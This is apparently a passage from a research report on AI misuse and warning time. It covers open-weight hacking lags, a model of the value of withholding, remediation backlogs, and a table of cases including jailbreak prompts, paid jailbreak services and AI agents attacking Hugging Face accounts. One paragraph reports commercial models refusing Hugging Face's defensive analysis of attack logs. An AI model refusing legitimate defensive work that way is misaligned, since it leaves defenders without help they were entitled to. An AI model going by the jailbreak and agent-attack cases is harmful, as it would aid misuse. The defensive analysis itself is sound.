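The average lag does not show when a particular capability will spread. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Adding a lag of four to seven months would put open-weight equivalents between August and November. AISI warned against that extrapolation because open-weight developers might not be able to repeat such large jumps. In mid-October the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3, was still six to seven months behind, so at best it had just caught up with the April releases.

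Many people usually have to wait longer before they can use a capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that the developer of Kimi K3, a very large model whose parameters were released in July 2026, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that run on consumer hardware match the frontier within about a year. The lag for ordinary users may therefore be closer to a year than to four months, unless someone else runs the model for them.

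The release of an easier tool is a more direct signal. A defender can measure how long a novice needs to use it and how much each attempt costs on the day it comes out. Anyone who tried the program behind the November 2025 jump would have noticed, before any download count changed, that it replaced specialised work with one command. Costs can also fall abruptly. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model got less far.

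Such a test could show that a tool would let many more people get past a control, but not whether they want to. Most easy-to-use tools presumably attract hardly any users, so this signal produces many false alarms. But it comes before adoption, when a small response can still be enough.

### Who gains from delay

Developers sometimes withhold a model, or give it to selected defenders first, to create warning time on purpose. Commey models when this works. Suppose that defenders finish putting protection in place at a rate of μ a year, adversaries obtain a comparable model at a rate of λ a year, and the defenders' exclusive access lasts τ years. The probability that the defenders finish before the adversaries catch up and before the exclusive access ends is

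P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a year of exclusive access gives a probability of 11%, and a longer period would hardly help because the maximum is one in nine. In Commey's main example, defenders need about five months and adversaries about a year, and the probability is 70%.

The formula assumes that adversaries are as likely to catch up on the first day as on any other. That is reasonable for theft but not for a competing model that takes months to build. If defenders need three months on average and adversaries five and a half, the formula gives a probability of at most 65%, however long exclusive access lasts. It would be 84% if adversaries always needed exactly five and a half months. Commey also warns that the lag between model releases is not the time a given adversary needs, because some can steal a model or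 buy access through intermediaries.

Withholding a model delays some groups much more than others. With Commey's example rates, 39% of sophisticated adversaries would still lack a substitute after a year, compared with 50% of ordinary defenders and nearly all casual misusers, who rarely have another way to get one. Withholding should therefore do more to delay widespread misuse than to stop a skilled group. It can also leave small defenders without help for longer than the attackers they worry about most.

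AI controls hindered a defender during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Commey recounts that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands, so it finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. One case can't show how often this happens, and Commey's rates are illustrative rather than estimated. In a comparison of four release policies, keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 8% of scenarios under a narrow set of assumptions and 32% under a wide one.

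More time helps only if defenders can act on what they learn. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models organisations that use AI to find flaws in their own software. Once usable findings arrive faster than staff can fix them, the backlog grows, and urgent flaws wait behind trivial ones. Faghani suggests that separating systems from one another can limit the damage more than faster repairs can, but the main simulated comparison favoured faster repairs. In that comparison, which used invented inputs, doubling repair capacity reduced the measure of overall risk to 0.66, while weakening the links between systems by 60% reduced it only to 0.83.

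In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of these firms with Chinese technology firms, which could not get access. The US firms' disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms', and vendors took no longer to fix the flaws. Repair therefore did not become a bottleneck for these firms, although Mosk could not observe whether their customers installed the fixes.

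It is less clear that attackers lost anything. The share of the US firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms' share. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, which suggests the share fell because the firms were disclosing many flaws that attackers weren't using. A benefit could still appear later, since attacks in mid-2026 probably relied on flaws that attackers had found before the programme began.

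In Mosk's results, EPSS gave the additional flaws about the same scores as earlier ones, so anyone adding up the scores would have expected attacks to increase along with disclosures, but they did not. Attackers may have been able to use only a limited number of flaws at a time. Similarly, a sudden increase in the supply of evasion tools need not bring a matching increase in use.

False alarms create a backlog too. In late 2025, developers published between 140 and 188 applications based on uncensored models each month. An alarm with the error rates in the one-in-a-hundred example would go off for 15 to 20 of them. If a team could investigate ten a month, it would have 30 to 60 unexamined alarms after six months, and each new one would wait three to six months. A tool that doubled every two weeks would have gone from 1% to 11% long before the team looked at it.

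### Warning time in the documented cases

Only the history of celebrity image models has dates for every step. Nobody recorded when most of the controls failed, so the table ends the warning time at the tool's takeoff and measures the response time from the first signal. For celebrity image models, uploads jumped nine months after the first signal, a press report. The ban came nine months after the jump, so the usable warning time was minus nine months. If the hosting site had acted within a month of the report, as fast as it later did under pressure from payment companies, it would have acted at least eight months before uploads jumped.

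Investigators reconstructed the times afterwards, so the figure for the AI agents is the most time a perfect monitor could have given defenders, counting from when the agents first gained access to Hugging Face accounts. A monitor that recognised the agents' preparations could have added roughly 20 hours.

| Adoption history | First signal | Takeoff | Response | Usable warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
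| Uncensored language models | November 2025: new program accounts for over half of new originals | November 2025 | No large-scale removal | None |
| Jailbreak prompts | December 2022: prompts shared online | Unknown | November 2023: update disables most tested prompts | Unknown |
| Paid jailbreak services | July–August 2023: listings rise from two to 12 | No lasting takeoff recorded | January 2024: OpenAI retires models behind some services | Not applicable; probably a false alarm |
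| Humanisers | September 2023 or earlier: web address registered | Unknown | 2025: Turnitin adds detection of humanised text | Unknown |
| Celebrity image models | November 2023: press report on rewards | August 2024 | May 2025: Civitai bans models of real people | −9 months |
| Undressing apps | 2019: first widely reported app | Unknown | May 2026: US removal deadline; December 2026: EU ban | Unknown |
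| Agents attacking Hugging Face | 10 July 2026, 09:40 UTC: first working access to accounts | 11 July 2026, about 05:00 UTC | Time needed unknown | Less than 20 hours |
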